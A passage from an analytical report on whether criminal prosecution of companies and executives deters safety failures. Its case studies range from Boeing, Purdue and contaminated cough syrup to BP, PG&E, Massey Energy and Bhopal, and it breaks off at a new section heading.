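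O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 anyway. He agreed with the victims' families that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to keep passengers safe, but said he could not refuse prosecutors' request merely because he disagreed with them about the public interest. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026. It held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately, and that the law on victims' rights gave the court no power to review the dismissal on its merits (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026).

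Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement. That may not worry the company, which broke the last one and avoided a conviction. Claypool had already found that prosecutors rarely penalize breaches, and other companies can now see how the government treated a breach by a manufacturer whose aircraft had killed 346 people. The case therefore shows how little certainty these agreements offer, but it is weaker evidence of what a conviction would achieve.

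Civil regulators could act faster. Within weeks of the door panel failure, the FAA grounded similar aircraft for inspection and stopped Boeing from increasing production of the 737 Max. A production limit costs a manufacturer money every month until its factory improves, and the regulator can impose it without proving intent. No one has measured how much the limit improved safety, but unlike the fraud charge, it addressed the manufacturing problem.

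### A manslaughter trial for flight 447

French prosecutors can charge companies with causing deaths through carelessness, so their cases need not focus on deception as American ones do. They did so after an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had switched off, and the pilots had lost control.

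A Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter in April 2023. It found that both had been negligent in several respects, including Airbus's handling of earlier sensor problems, but that nobody could prove with certainty that this negligence had caused the crash. Prosecutors had recommended acquittal, but they then appealed. At the second trial, in autumn 2025, they asked the court to convict both companies. The court set its ruling for 21 May 2026.

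A conviction carried a maximum fine of €225,000 for each company, which was trivial for either, so any deterrence would have to come from damage to their reputations. It would also come very late. European regulators ordered airlines to replace the suspect sensors, and the airlines did so within months of the crash, removing the fault more than 13 years before the first verdict. The case also shows why American prosecutors may prefer to charge fraud even where a homicide law is available, because to prove fraud they need not show that the crash would have been avoided if the company had told the truth.

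## Medicines, medical devices and food

American prosecutors usually have to prove what a carmaker's managers knew before they can convict them. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors don't need that proof in cases about food, medicines and medical devices. If strict personal liability makes products safer, the effect should show up in this sector.

### Where the doctrine came from

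In 1937 an American medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, killed about 100 people. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made it a crime to sell adulterated or misbranded products. The basic offence does not require intent.

Joseph Dotterweich managed a company that repackaged other firms' drugs and mislabelled some of them. The jury could not reach a verdict on the company but convicted Dotterweich. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, although prosecutors had not shown that he meant to break the law or took part in the mislabelling. According to *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2022), the Court reasoned that Congress had put the burden on the people best able to find and fix a danger.

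*United States v. Park* (Burger 1975) concerned John Park, the chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found rodents in Acme's Baltimore warehouse and written to Park, who left the matter to subordinates he trusted. When the inspectors returned, the warehouse still had rodents. The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction because he had the authority to get the problem fixed. His fine was $50 on each of five counts.

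An executive convicted this way today can get up to a year in prison, or up to three years if prosecutors prove intent to defraud or mislead. The main defence is that preventing the violation was "objectively impossible".

In theory, the doctrine gives executives less reason to avoid bad news. If vehicle law had included it, GM's "champions" would have had a reason to find out about the ignition switch defect, because ignorance would not have protected them.

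### How often prosecutors use it

Daval and colleagues searched court records and press releases for drug and device executives charged under the doctrine since 2000. They found 13, at six companies. Eleven pleaded guilty and juries convicted the other two. Their sentences ranged from no jail time to nine months. Of the 16 largest drug company settlements over violations of the act from 2000 to 2015, only one led to such charges against executives.

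Prosecutions under the responsible corporate officer doctrine may once have been more common. Fleder (2013), in *The Prosecution of Gary D. Osborn*, attributes "hundreds" of misdemeanour prosecutions to it. That total could include food cases and older ones, which Daval and colleagues left out. However, FDLI's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* (2018) describes cases as rare in the three decades after Park.

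Even the 13 recent cases provide little evidence about strict liability. In ten of them, prosecutors alleged that the executive was personally involved, which the doctrine does not require. The other three defendants were executives of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Only one of the 13 cases concerned a manufacturing fault, which made morphine tablets inconsistent in size. The heaviest sentences went to four executives of Synthes, a device maker that ran unapproved tests of a bone cement on patients, two of whom died.

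Daval and colleagues argue that violations are so frequent and serious that the doctrine must deter too little, if at all. That is a reasonable conclusion when prosecution is so unlikely, but regular prosecutions might work better. No study appears to have linked these prosecutions to later recalls or inspection results, and one manufacturing case would be far too few for a useful comparison.

*No Walk in the Park* (Wasserstein and Ellison, 2022), a reply by two lawyers who advise the industry, objects to prosecuting people who neither took part in a violation nor knew about it. The objection is mainly about fairness, but punishing careful executives would also give them less reason to be careful.

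For executives, losing their career may be a bigger threat than the sentence. The government barred the three Purdue executives from its health programmes for 12 years and was still defending the ban in court in 2011, according to Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability*. Public Citizen, in *Twenty-Seven Years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties*, knew of no parent company that the government had ever excluded from Medicare and Medicaid. Excluding a large drug maker would cut patients off from its medicines, so the threat is more believable against a person than against a company.

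Federal policy has since turned against strict liability. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump described strict liability offences as "generally disfavored" and directed agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. The Justice Department also broke up its Consumer Protection Branch, which had handled many criminal cases under the 1938 act, and moved that work elsewhere. Executives who are unaware of a violation probably face less risk of prosecution now than at any time since the Purdue case revived the doctrine in 2007.

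### Long sentences for contaminated products

The longest prison terms in this sector came from ordinary felony charges, which require proof of intent or knowledge.

| Company | Harm | Product withdrawn | Main criminal sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut Corporation of America | 9 deaths from salmonella | 2009 | 28 years for the chief executive, 2015 |
| New England Compounding Center | More than 60 deaths from fungal infections | 2012 | 9 years for its head in 2017, later raised to 14½ |
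| Quality Egg | About 1,900 reported salmonella cases | 2010 | 3 months each for the owner and his son, 2015 |
| Merck | Heart attacks linked to the painkiller Vioxx | 2004 | Misdemeanour plea by the company, 2011 |

The two egg executives were convicted as responsible corporate officers. In each case the dangerous product was off the market years before sentencing, so the punishment could make people safer only by changing later conduct.

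Peanut Corporation's managers shipped products with false safety certificates, and shipped some after tests had found salmonella. The company's chief executive, Stewart Parnell, received what was then by far the longest American sentence in a food safety case. The company went bankrupt in 2009, so it has no later safety record from which to judge whether the punishment worked.

Parnell's conviction did not lead every food company to disclose contamination. In February 2015, five months after the verdict, Texas officials told the ice cream maker Blue Bell that two of its products contained listeria, a bacterium that can be fatal. Blue Bell had its drivers take the products off the shelves but did not announce a recall or warn people who had already bought them. Like Toyota when it changed its pedals in Europe, Blue Bell removed some of the danger without telling the public. We can't infer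 from one company's conduct how many others the verdict deterred.

The New England Compounding Center was licensed as a pharmacy, which normally prepares medicines for individual patients, but it made injections in bulk. The FDA sent it a warning letter in 2006, but the extent of the agency's powers was unclear, and state officials did most of the supervision. In 2012 contaminated steroid injections caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis. A jury later convicted the company's head, Barry Cadden, of racketeering and fraud but not of murder.

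Congress changed the law in November 2013, more than a year before prosecutors charged Cadden. Compounders that make sterile drugs in bulk can now register as "outsourcing facilities", which must meet manufacturing standards and accept regular FDA inspections, but voluntary registration weakens the law.

The United States has had no compounding outbreak of similar size since. But disasters this large are rare, and the new law, extra inspections and the prosecution came within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. If the danger fell soon after 2013, Cadden's sentence in 2017 cannot have been the reason, although fear of charges might have contributed.

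### Purdue's second conviction

Purdue is the clearest failure of specific deterrence in this sector. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about OxyContin's risk of addiction, and it and three executives paid more than $600 million. The executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and received probation. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to three more felonies and admitted to a conspiracy that ran from May 2007, the month of the first pleas, until 2017.

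The first punishment therefore did not stop the company from committing similar offences over the same drug. But nobody went to prison, and prosecutors did not charge the Sackler family, who owned the company. The case is better evidence about the effects of fines and probation than about the effect prison would have had.

Purdue's 2020 settlement was nominally worth $8.3 billion, the largest listed in *Thirty-One Years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties* (Abrams and Wolfe, 2024), but the company was already bankrupt and could not pay most of it. *Harmful Marketing*, a review of how marketing affects health, cites an estimate that the Sacklers, who owned Purdue, still made at least $4 billion. A company has little left to lose once its owners have taken out the profits, which is the problem of limited assets that Becker's model predicts.

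### Vioxx and the charge that missed the danger

Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits. In 2011 it agreed to pay $950 million to federal and state governments and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The crime was promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, so the charge did not concern heart attacks.

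Private lawsuits cost Merck about five times as much as the government cases and were more closely connected to the danger, but they may still have been too small to deter it. *Harmful Marketing* cites an estimate that Merck made at least $2 billion from Vioxx after all penalties and settlements. Merck could have sold some Vioxx lawfully with a proper warning, so this estimate does not prove that the company would do it again. The $2 billion would have to be compared with the profit Merck would have made by warning doctors early, which nobody knows.

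### Most penalties concern marketing and prices

Headline figures for the drug industry suggest that punishment does little to deter misconduct. Arnold, Stewart and Beck (2020) found that 22 of 26 large firms had paid a total of $33 billion in penalties for illegal activities between 2003 and 2016. Abrams and Wolfe counted 482 settlements and judgments worth $62.3 billion from 1991 to 2021. Forty-one companies had more than one federal settlement, and Pfizer had the most, with 15.

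Very little of this money related to faulty products. The table shows Abrams and Wolfe's figures for selected types of violation. Some settlements involved several types, and $20.2 billion of the penalties could not be assigned to a single type.

| Violation | Times cited | Penalties for that violation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging government health programmes | 210 | $6.9 billion |
| Unlawful promotion | 141 | $22.3 billion |
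| Kickbacks | 95 | $4.7 billion |
| Concealing data | 18 | $0.3 billion |
| Poor manufacturing | 12 | $1.8 billion |

Poor manufacturing accounted for about 2 percent of the violations and 3 percent of the money paid. GlaxoSmithKline's $750 million settlement in 2010 made up more than two fifths of that 3 percent. A company's repeated penalties for overcharging Medicaid are almost no evidence of whether its factories are clean.

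Marketing and safety overlap more than the table suggests. Purdue's promotion harmed people even though its tablets contained what the label said. But stopping misleading promotion takes different work from finding a contaminated batch, so a penalty that gets a company to do one might not get it to do the other.

The prosecution of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, is one of the few manufacturing cases that can test specific deterrence. In May 2013 the company pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million. By January 2014 the FDA had barred imports from two more of its plants. Some of the problems at those plants probably predated the plea, and a company with Ranbaxy's record attracts inspectors. Still, a large criminal settlement had not prompted the company to fix all its factories before the FDA acted.

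For marketing offences, penalties have often been too small to deter. *Pharmaceutical Manufacturer Kickback Resolutions and Associated Financial Penalties, 2000-2025* (Liu, Ross and colleagues, 2026) covers 64 cases in which drug makers allegedly paid doctors and others to boost prescriptions. Only 11 of the cases had any criminal component. The companies paid penalties equal to 2.2 percent of the American revenue from the drugs involved during the years of the alleged kickbacks. At that rate, a scheme that raised sales by 3 percent would have been profitable even if the company were certain to be caught, assuming extra pills cost almost nothing to make and ignoring the cost of the kickbacks. Eleven companies settled more than once.

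Counts of repeat offenders make deterrence look weaker than it is, because large companies have many chances to offend. Pfizer's history is better evidence of weak deterrence. The company had already signed three corporate integrity agreements, which are promises to improve compliance, when it signed another as part of a $2.3 billion settlement in 2009. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* notes that this settlement was reportedly equal to less than three weeks of Pfizer's sales.

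Governments reached 203 settlements with drug makers from 2010 to 2013, but only 70 from 2018 to 2021. Abrams and Wolfe suggest that companies may have adapted to avoid charges of promoting unapproved uses, but that enforcement may also have been inadequate. We can't tell from the number of settlements alone which explanation is right.

### Factory inspections and recalls

The best evidence on product faults in this sector concerns inspections. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared the results of 4,767 FDA inspections of device factories with 2,863 later recalls. Poor results predicted recalls, but only when the investigator was visiting that factory for the first time.

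The risk of a recall was 21 percent higher after the same investigator's second inspection of a factory and 57 percent higher after the third, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). The researchers suspect that managers relax once they know the investigator. They estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in travel costs. That is $8,000 per recall prevented, surely far less than most recalls cost.

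The estimate assumes that an investigator's familiarity with a factory leads to more recalls. The FDA did not assign investigators at random, and if it tended to send the same person back to troubled factories, rotation would prevent fewer recalls than estimated. The study also compared only inspected factories, so it does not show how many recalls inspections themselves prevent.

Ball told Cutting Tool Engineering that recalls are a more objective measure than violations because they are hard to manipulate, although some carmakers have delayed recalls for years. But if managers had hidden more problems from an investigator they knew well, recalls should have fallen after repeat visits, at least at first. They rose, so concealment is unlikely to explain the result.

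Companies may also learn from their own failures. *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry* found that device makers became less likely to have a recall as they experienced more of them, even though the financial consequences were not severe. They may have fixed their processes without heavy punishment, or become more reluctant to announce recalls.

### Poisoned cough syrup

Diethylene glycol, the solvent that killed Americans in 1937, has continued to kill children elsewhere. It can contaminate the harmless solvents used in syrups, and a laboratory test can detect it before a batch goes on sale. In 2022 contaminated syrups made by Indian companies were linked to the deaths of about 70 children in The Gambia and 68 in Uzbekistan.

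In February 2024 a court in Uzbekistan sentenced 23 people, with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to the BBC's *Uzbekistan*. The head of the company that imported the syrup from the Indian manufacturer Marion Biotech received the longest term (Eurasianet's *Uzbekistan*, 2024). The former head of the state drug agency received 18 years and two deputies 16 years each, RFE/RL reported. Prosecutors had alleged that the importer's chief executive paid officials $33,000 to skip mandatory testing, which he denied (JURIST's *Uzbekistan prosecutors allege distributors of deadly cough syrup bribed officials*, 2023).

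Those sentences could deter bribery in Uzbekistan, but they posed little threat to factory owners in India. JURIST reported that Indian authorities had cancelled Marion's manufacturing licence. However, *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (Goyal and Raju, 2026) found that Marion and two other Indian companies linked to children's deaths had faced no consequences in India and that their businesses were unaffected. Both accounts could be right if Marion later got its licence back.

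In a similar case in 2025, more than 20 children in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh died after taking Coldrif, a syrup made by Sresan Pharmaceuticals. Later reports put the death toll at 25 or 26.

Since 2008, Indian law had already punished making adulterated drugs with ten years to life in prison, as *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* explains. But a manufacturer who had seen what happened to Marion could reasonably doubt that anyone would impose that sentence. South Korean executives had similar reasons to doubt that anyone would impose SAPA's penalties.

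From June 2023 India required exporters to have cough syrup tested at an approved laboratory before shipping it, but did not require this test for syrup sold in India, where the 2025 deaths occurred. The outbreak shows that the threat of life imprisonment did not make up for the lack of this test at home, though one outbreak is not enough to prove that the export tests work.

The authorities moved faster after these deaths. Police arrested Sresan's owner within days of the news. He was still in custody in December 2026, when a court refused him bail, according to Kumar (2026) in the Hindi newspaper *Dainik Jagran*. A solvent supplier and a sales representative had received bail in July, according to *Coldriff Cough Syrup Deaths* (Pahwa, 2026). Seeing an owner jailed for more than a year without a verdict may frighten other manufacturers more than a law they had never seen enforced.

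India also charged a doctor, whom prosecutors accuse of continuing to prescribe Coldrif. The Supreme Court refused him bail in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (2026). Punishing doctors might make them stop prescribing a medicine sooner when patients fall ill. It would not have prevented the first deaths, because a doctor can't see diethylene glycol in syrup, but the manufacturer could have tested for it.

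## Industrial disasters and companies convicted more than once

BP's refining subsidiary was on probation for an explosion that had killed 15 people when a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in April 2010 and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was on probation over a gas explosion that had killed eight when one of its power lines started the Camp Fire in November 2018. Punishment did not prevent a second disaster at either company, but most of the criminal penalties were tiny compared with what the same disasters cost in other ways.

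| Disaster | Deaths | Criminal penalty for the company | Main civil costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP, Texas City refinery, 2005 | 15 | $50 million | At least $1.6 billion for victims; more than $100 million in civil fines |
| BP, Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 | $4 billion | About $50 billion |
| PG&E, San Bruno pipeline, 2010 | 8 | $3 million | $1.6 billion regulatory penalty; more than $500 million for victims |
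| PG&E, Camp Fire, 2018 | 85 | About $3.5 million | Part of $25.5 billion in settlements covering several fires |
| Massey, Upper Big Branch mine, 2010 | 29 | None; a non-prosecution agreement worth $209 million | $265 million for shareholders; undisclosed sums for families |
| Union Carbide, Bhopal, 1984 | Thousands | About $11,000 for its Indian subsidiary | $470 million |

### BP between Texas City and the Gulf

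Shortly before the March 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, an internal report warned that the plant might kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months, according to ProPublica's *Feds Let BP Off Probation Despite Pending Safety Violations*. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which shot out of an open stack and exploded. All the dead were in or around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the unit, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

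Within six months of the blast, in September 2005, BP agreed to pay the workplace regulator, OSHA, a then-record $21 million and to fix the hazards. The criminal case took four years. BP pleaded guilty to a felony under the Clean Air Act in October 2007, and in March 2009 a judge approved the plea deal, which included a $50 million fine and three years' probation. Victims had argued for up to $3.2 billion, which ABA Journal's *BP Pleads Guilty in Texas Refinery Explosion That Killed 15* put at roughly triple the refinery's profit in the year before the blast. That implies the fine was about 5 percent of the refinery's profit that year. It was less than one day's profit for BP as a whole, which made about $21 billion in 2007.

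Four more workers died in separate accidents at the refinery between July 2006 and October 2008, according to OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet*. One was electrocuted and two were crushed, in accidents that had little to do with the risk of an explosion. The fourth died when the top of a pressure vessel blew off. When OSHA inspected the refinery again in 2009, it found 270 failures to carry out the 2005 settlement and 439 new violations that it considered wilful.

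OSHA's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010) acknowledges that BP had made many safety changes after the settlement, and the Department of Justice's *BP Products to Pay Largest Single-facility Clean Air Act Penalty* puts the cost of its corrective work at about $1.4 billion. That was about ten times the $137 million BP paid in federal fines for safety violations at the refinery, of which only $50 million was criminal. The repair orders probably affected BP more than the fines did.

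The guilty plea strengthened those orders by making compliance with the OSHA settlement a condition of probation. But in September 2010, after BP had agreed to pay OSHA another $50.6 million, the Justice Department decided not to revoke the probation, according to ISHN's *Despite earlier warnings, Justice Dept. won't revoke BP's probation* (2010). The department let the probation expire in March 2012 while BP was still negotiating over more than 400 violations, which the department regarded as separate from the criminal case. A BP executive could have concluded that violating probation carried no greater penalty than violating a civil settlement.

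The Deepwater Horizon exploded only 13 months after the sentence, too soon to be a good test of probation, but the disaster is a better test of whether five years of investigations, lawsuits and fines had changed the company. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout* (2012) reports that refiners had made progress in tracking the warning signs of major accidents, but that BP and others had not effectively applied the lessons of Texas City offshore. Managers there still judged safety largely by counting personal injuries, such as those from trips and falls. On the day of the blowout, executives had flown to the rig partly to praise the crew for its low injury rate. Just before the Texas City explosion, contract workers had returned from a lunch celebrating an excellent injury record.

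Becker's model does not fit this failure well, because BP was trying to reward safety but used a measure that could not show the danger. A larger fine for Texas City might have made managers watch the same measure more closely.

### The $4 billion plea

In January 2013 BP's exploration subsidiary pleaded guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter, two environmental crimes and misleading Congress about how fast the oil was leaking. The Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty* calls the $4 billion penalty the largest criminal resolution in American history.

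Very little of the penalty was for the deaths. The maximum fine for manslaughter was $500,000 per count, so BP paid $5.5 million for the 11 deaths, compared with $100 million for killing migratory birds. Prosecutors reached the larger sums through a law that allows a fine of up to twice the financial loss from a crime. The Department of Justice's *Joint Memorandum in Support of Proposed Guilty Plea* (2013) warns that prosecutors might not have been able to use this law if BP had contested it in court, in which case the maximum fine could have been $8.19 million. The record penalty therefore depended on BP's consent. The same law would allow a smaller fine for a defect that killed people without causing much financial loss.

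The $4 billion was a small part of what the spill cost BP. In 2015 the company estimated its total obligations from the spill at $53.8 billion, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Manslaughter Charges Dropped for BP Supervisors in Oil Spill* (2015). Without the $4 billion, a bill of about $50 billion would have deterred other oil companies from careless drilling almost as much.

Prosecuting individuals could have added a threat that the civil cases lacked, but those prosecutions mostly failed. Prosecutors charged four employees but dropped the manslaughter charges against two of them, rig supervisors Donald Vidrine and Robert Kaluza, who had overseen a botched pressure test. Vidrine got 10 months' probation for a misdemeanour, the Associated Press (2016) reported, and Kaluza was acquitted. The most senior defendant, David Rainey, was found not guilty of understating the size of the spill,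 and the fourth, an engineer, pleaded guilty to a minor charge. Insurance Journal (2016) notes that nobody in BP's onshore chain of command for the well was charged. Senior managers elsewhere had little reason to expect prison for a similar disaster.

After the blowout, BP gave a central safety department the power to stop operations, audited more than 90 contracts and dropped 28 contractors. BP told the court that much of this happened by the end of 2011, more than a year before the plea. The prospect of charges may have encouraged the changes, but so would the disaster itself, which had already cost the company tens of billions of dollars.

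BP has had no disaster on the same scale since. In September 2022, a fire at its refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers who worked there. Liquid had overfilled a vessel, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) found similarities to Texas City. A near miss in 2019 had revealed the danger, but BP's investigators proposed no action to stop the vessel from filling. The 2022 fire was the largest fatal incident at a BP-run American refinery in 17 years. That gap is mildly encouraging, although BP sold the Texas City refinery in 2013 and so had fewer refineries where an explosion could happen.

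There is less evidence that the case reformed other offshore drillers. A draft Chemical Safety Board report found that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance" persisted in the Gulf six years after the blowout, according to ISHN's *CSB* (2016).

### PG&E's five years of probation

In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco. A jury convicted the company of six felonies in 2016, five for breaking pipeline safety rules and one for obstructing the investigation. Prosecutors had sought a fine of up to $562 million under the same law they used against BP, but they dropped that request during the trial, which left a maximum of $3 million. PG&E had to pay the full $3 million. The state regulator had already imposed a penalty of $1.6 billion.

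Probation was therefore the main part of the criminal sentence, and it lasted five years, the legal maximum. In *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022), Judge William Alsup, who supervised the probation, wrote that the court had tried hard to rehabilitate the company but that "I must acknowledge failure". By his count, PG&E started at least 31 wildfires while on probation, killing 113 people and burning 23,956 structures.

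The Camp Fire was by far the deadliest. It began when a worn hook broke on a transmission tower about a century old, and it destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Lawsuits had already driven PG&E into bankruptcy when it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter in 2020 and paid a fine of about $3.5 million, or roughly $41,000 per count.

Alsup blamed many of the other fires on trees that PG&E should have removed from around its local distribution lines. It had neglected this work for decades and left most of it to contractors, whom it then blamed in court. He estimated that the company was still at least seven years from catching up. He also thought it was too reluctant to switch off the power. In July 2021 PG&E left a ten-mile line live for more than nine hours while it traced a fault, although the line was supplying only some railway signals that had batteries. A tree resting on the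 wire started the second-largest wildfire in California's history.

These figures probably exaggerate how badly probation failed. Alsup did not compare them with PG&E's record before 2017, and California had become hotter and drier. A spark that would go out in a wet year can destroy a town in a dry one, although Alsup rightly replied that drought does not start fires. The sentence also did not originally target power lines, because the conviction concerned gas pipelines. But even on the gas side, the state regulator accused PG&E in 2018 of having falsified records about marking its buried pipes until 2017.

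Supervision had some effect. After fires in 2017, Alsup proposed making PG&E switch off endangered lines before windstorms. The company resisted and he did not order it, but PG&E later adopted its own shutoff programme. In the severe windstorms of 2019, none of its distribution lines started a fire, and photographs showed hundreds of trees and branches on lines it had switched off. After customers complained about the blackouts, PG&E loosened its criteria for shutoffs. In 2020, a tree fell on a live line and started a fire that killed four people. The programme seems to have worked while PG&E applied it strictly, but the court had left the company free to relax it.

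Judge Alsup could set stricter probation conditions, and he eventually required PG&E to hire at least 30 tree inspectors of its own. He had few ways to punish it for falling short, since it had already paid the maximum fine. In 2019 he barred it from paying dividends until it had cleared the trees near its power lines, but PG&E had already stopped paying them. Most customers could not punish it either, because they had no other electricity company to switch to.

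Prosecutors did not ask for an extension when PG&E's probation ended in January 2022, and the law may not have allowed one. Six days later the state gave PG&E a safety certificate, according to the University of San Diego's *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (2022). Charges over two later fires ended without convictions after PG&E reached civil settlements.

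### Upper Big Branch and deaths in coal mines

The coal company Massey Energy had also dealt with a criminal case shortly before its worst disaster. In 2006 a fire at its Aracoma mine in West Virginia killed two miners. In 2009 the subsidiary that ran the mine pleaded guilty to safety crimes and paid a $2.5 million fine, in a deal that protected Massey itself from prosecution. In April 2010 methane and coal dust exploded at Upper Big Branch, another Massey mine in the state, and killed 29 men.

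In this case prosecutors did charge a former chief executive, and in December 2015 a jury convicted Massey's Don Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. The crime was a misdemeanour, and the judge gave him the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. His pay for 2009 had been almost $18 million. Two less senior men got three years or more for felonies. One was a security chief who had lied to investigators and tried to destroy records. Lying to investigators thus carried a heavier penalty under federal law than conspiring to violate safety standards.

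Another coal company, Alpha Natural Resources, bought Massey in 2011 and signed a non-prosecution agreement worth about $209 million. The agreement required Alpha to spend at least $80 million of this on safety in its mines and $48 million on research. Unlike a fine, this spending could directly help prevent another explosion. But Alpha was paying for what Massey's managers had done before the purchase. Alpha went bankrupt in 2015, and nobody seems to have measured whether its mines became safer than its competitors'.

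The table gives rounded averages from the mine regulator's annual figures. It leaves out 2010, when 48 coal miners died.

| Years | Deaths per year | Miners | Deaths per 100,000 miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 30 | 111,000 | 27 |
| 2009 | 18 | 134,000 | 13 |
| 2011–2013 | 20 | 135,000 | 15 |
| 2016–2019 | 12 | 82,000 | 14 |

Deaths fell by about two fifths between 2011–2013 and 2016–2019, but so did the number of miners. The risk to each miner had halved before the Upper Big Branch explosion and barely changed afterwards, so the prosecutions cannot explain the improvement. The increase in inspections from late 2007 fits the timing better, although the 2009 figure covers a single year. The regulator's surprise inspections of troubled mines, which began after the explosion, had no obvious effect on the death rate either. But there were so few deaths that a fall of a quarter in the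 rate could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Verdicts after decades

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the subsidiary that ran the plant. In June 2010 an Indian court convicted seven of the subsidiary's former managers. It sentenced each to two years in prison and a fine of about $2,100, and all seven got bail the same day. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chief executive at the time of the leak, left India within days and died in 2014 without standing trial.

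At a discount rate of 7 percent, a dollar due in 25 years is worth about 18 cents today, so the delay shrank the penalty. By 2010 the defendants had also long since left their jobs and one had died, Union Carbide had sold its stake in the subsidiary, and another company had bought Union Carbide, so the sentence could not improve anyone's management of a chemical plant. The civil settlement took only four years, but its $470 million came to about $800 for each of the roughly 570,000 people whom India later recognized as victims.

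Safety rules changed long before the courts acted. In 1985 American chemical companies set up a centre to study how to prevent such accidents, and in 1986 Congress made companies disclose the dangerous chemicals they stored. After Texas City, the oil industry also changed its rules before the court acted. The Chemical Safety Board, which cannot fine or prosecute anyone, urged the industry to keep trailers away from dangerous units. By March 2008, a year before BP was sentenced, the industry had a standard banning lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas.

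Fear of future lawsuits or charges may have made companies more willing to accept these changes, so the law may have had some influence even where a verdict came slowly. Still, Steinzor (2016) concedes in *How Criminal Law Can Help Save the Environment* that criminal law is a last resort that comes after the harm is done. She prefers well-enforced regulation, and supports prosecuting executives largely because Congress has weakened the regulators.

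In Brazil, a second mining dam collapsed while the criminal case over the first was still pending. The first, which held mining waste near Mariana, collapsed in November 2015 and killed 19 people. Its owner, Samarco, was a joint venture of the mining companies Vale and BHP. Prosecutors charged 21 people with homicide the next year. Vale's new chief executive, appointed in 2017, adopted the motto "Mariana never again". In January 2019 one of Vale's own dams collapsed at Brumadinho, killing 270 people. The Mariana case ended in acquittals in November 2024.

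There had been no conviction over the earlier disaster when the Brumadinho dam failed, so the case can't show what a conviction would have done. It does suggest that neither pending homicide charges nor a chief executive's stated intentions were enough to get a dangerous dam fixed in time. Within a month of the failure, the mining regulator banned the type of dam involved in both disasters.

### The companies that did not fail again

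BP, PG&E and Massey are a misleading sample because they are famous partly for failing twice. Suppose prosecutors convict 100 companies after fatal disasters, and 20 of them would have another within ten years without punishment. If conviction prevents half of those disasters, ten companies will still have a second one, and newspapers will report that they had learned nothing. The ten prevented disasters will go unreported because nobody can tell which companies would have had them.

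Exxon may be one of the companies that reformed. In 1989 its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. A judge fined Exxon $150 million but cancelled $125 million of it, partly because of what the company had spent on the cleanup. Exxon then built a strict company-wide system for managing risk, and the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill later treated this as an example of successful reform. Between June 2007 and February 2010, OSHA cited BP's refineries for 760 "egregious" wilful violations and Exxon's for one.

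That comparison is somewhat unfair to BP, since many of its citations came from the follow-up inspection at Texas City. Exxon has had serious accidents too, including a refinery explosion in California in 2015. Exxon's reform is also hard to attribute to the criminal case. The company actually paid a $25 million fine, while the cleanup and civil claims cost it billions, and Congress tightened the rules for oil tankers in 1990.

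California's other two large private electricity companies are the closest thing to a comparison group for PG&E. San Diego Gas & Electric's lines started fires in 2007 that killed two people and destroyed more than 1,300 homes. The company paid over $2 billion in claims but was not convicted of a crime. It then installed a dense network of weather stations and began switching off lines in dangerous winds, years before PG&E did, and its equipment has not caused a comparable fire since. In 2017 the state regulator refused to let it charge customers for $379 million of its remaining costs from the fires, so its shareholders paid them.

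Civil liability does not reliably produce that result. Southern California Edison faced the same liability rules and also had no conviction, yet its equipment started a fire on the day the Camp Fire began, and three people died in it. San Diego's utility also had an easier job than PG&E, because its territory is less than a tenth as large. Its record shows that a utility can reform without being prosecuted, but three companies are too few to tell whether PG&E would have done better or worse without prosecution.

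## Whether the threat of prosecution suppresses safety reporting

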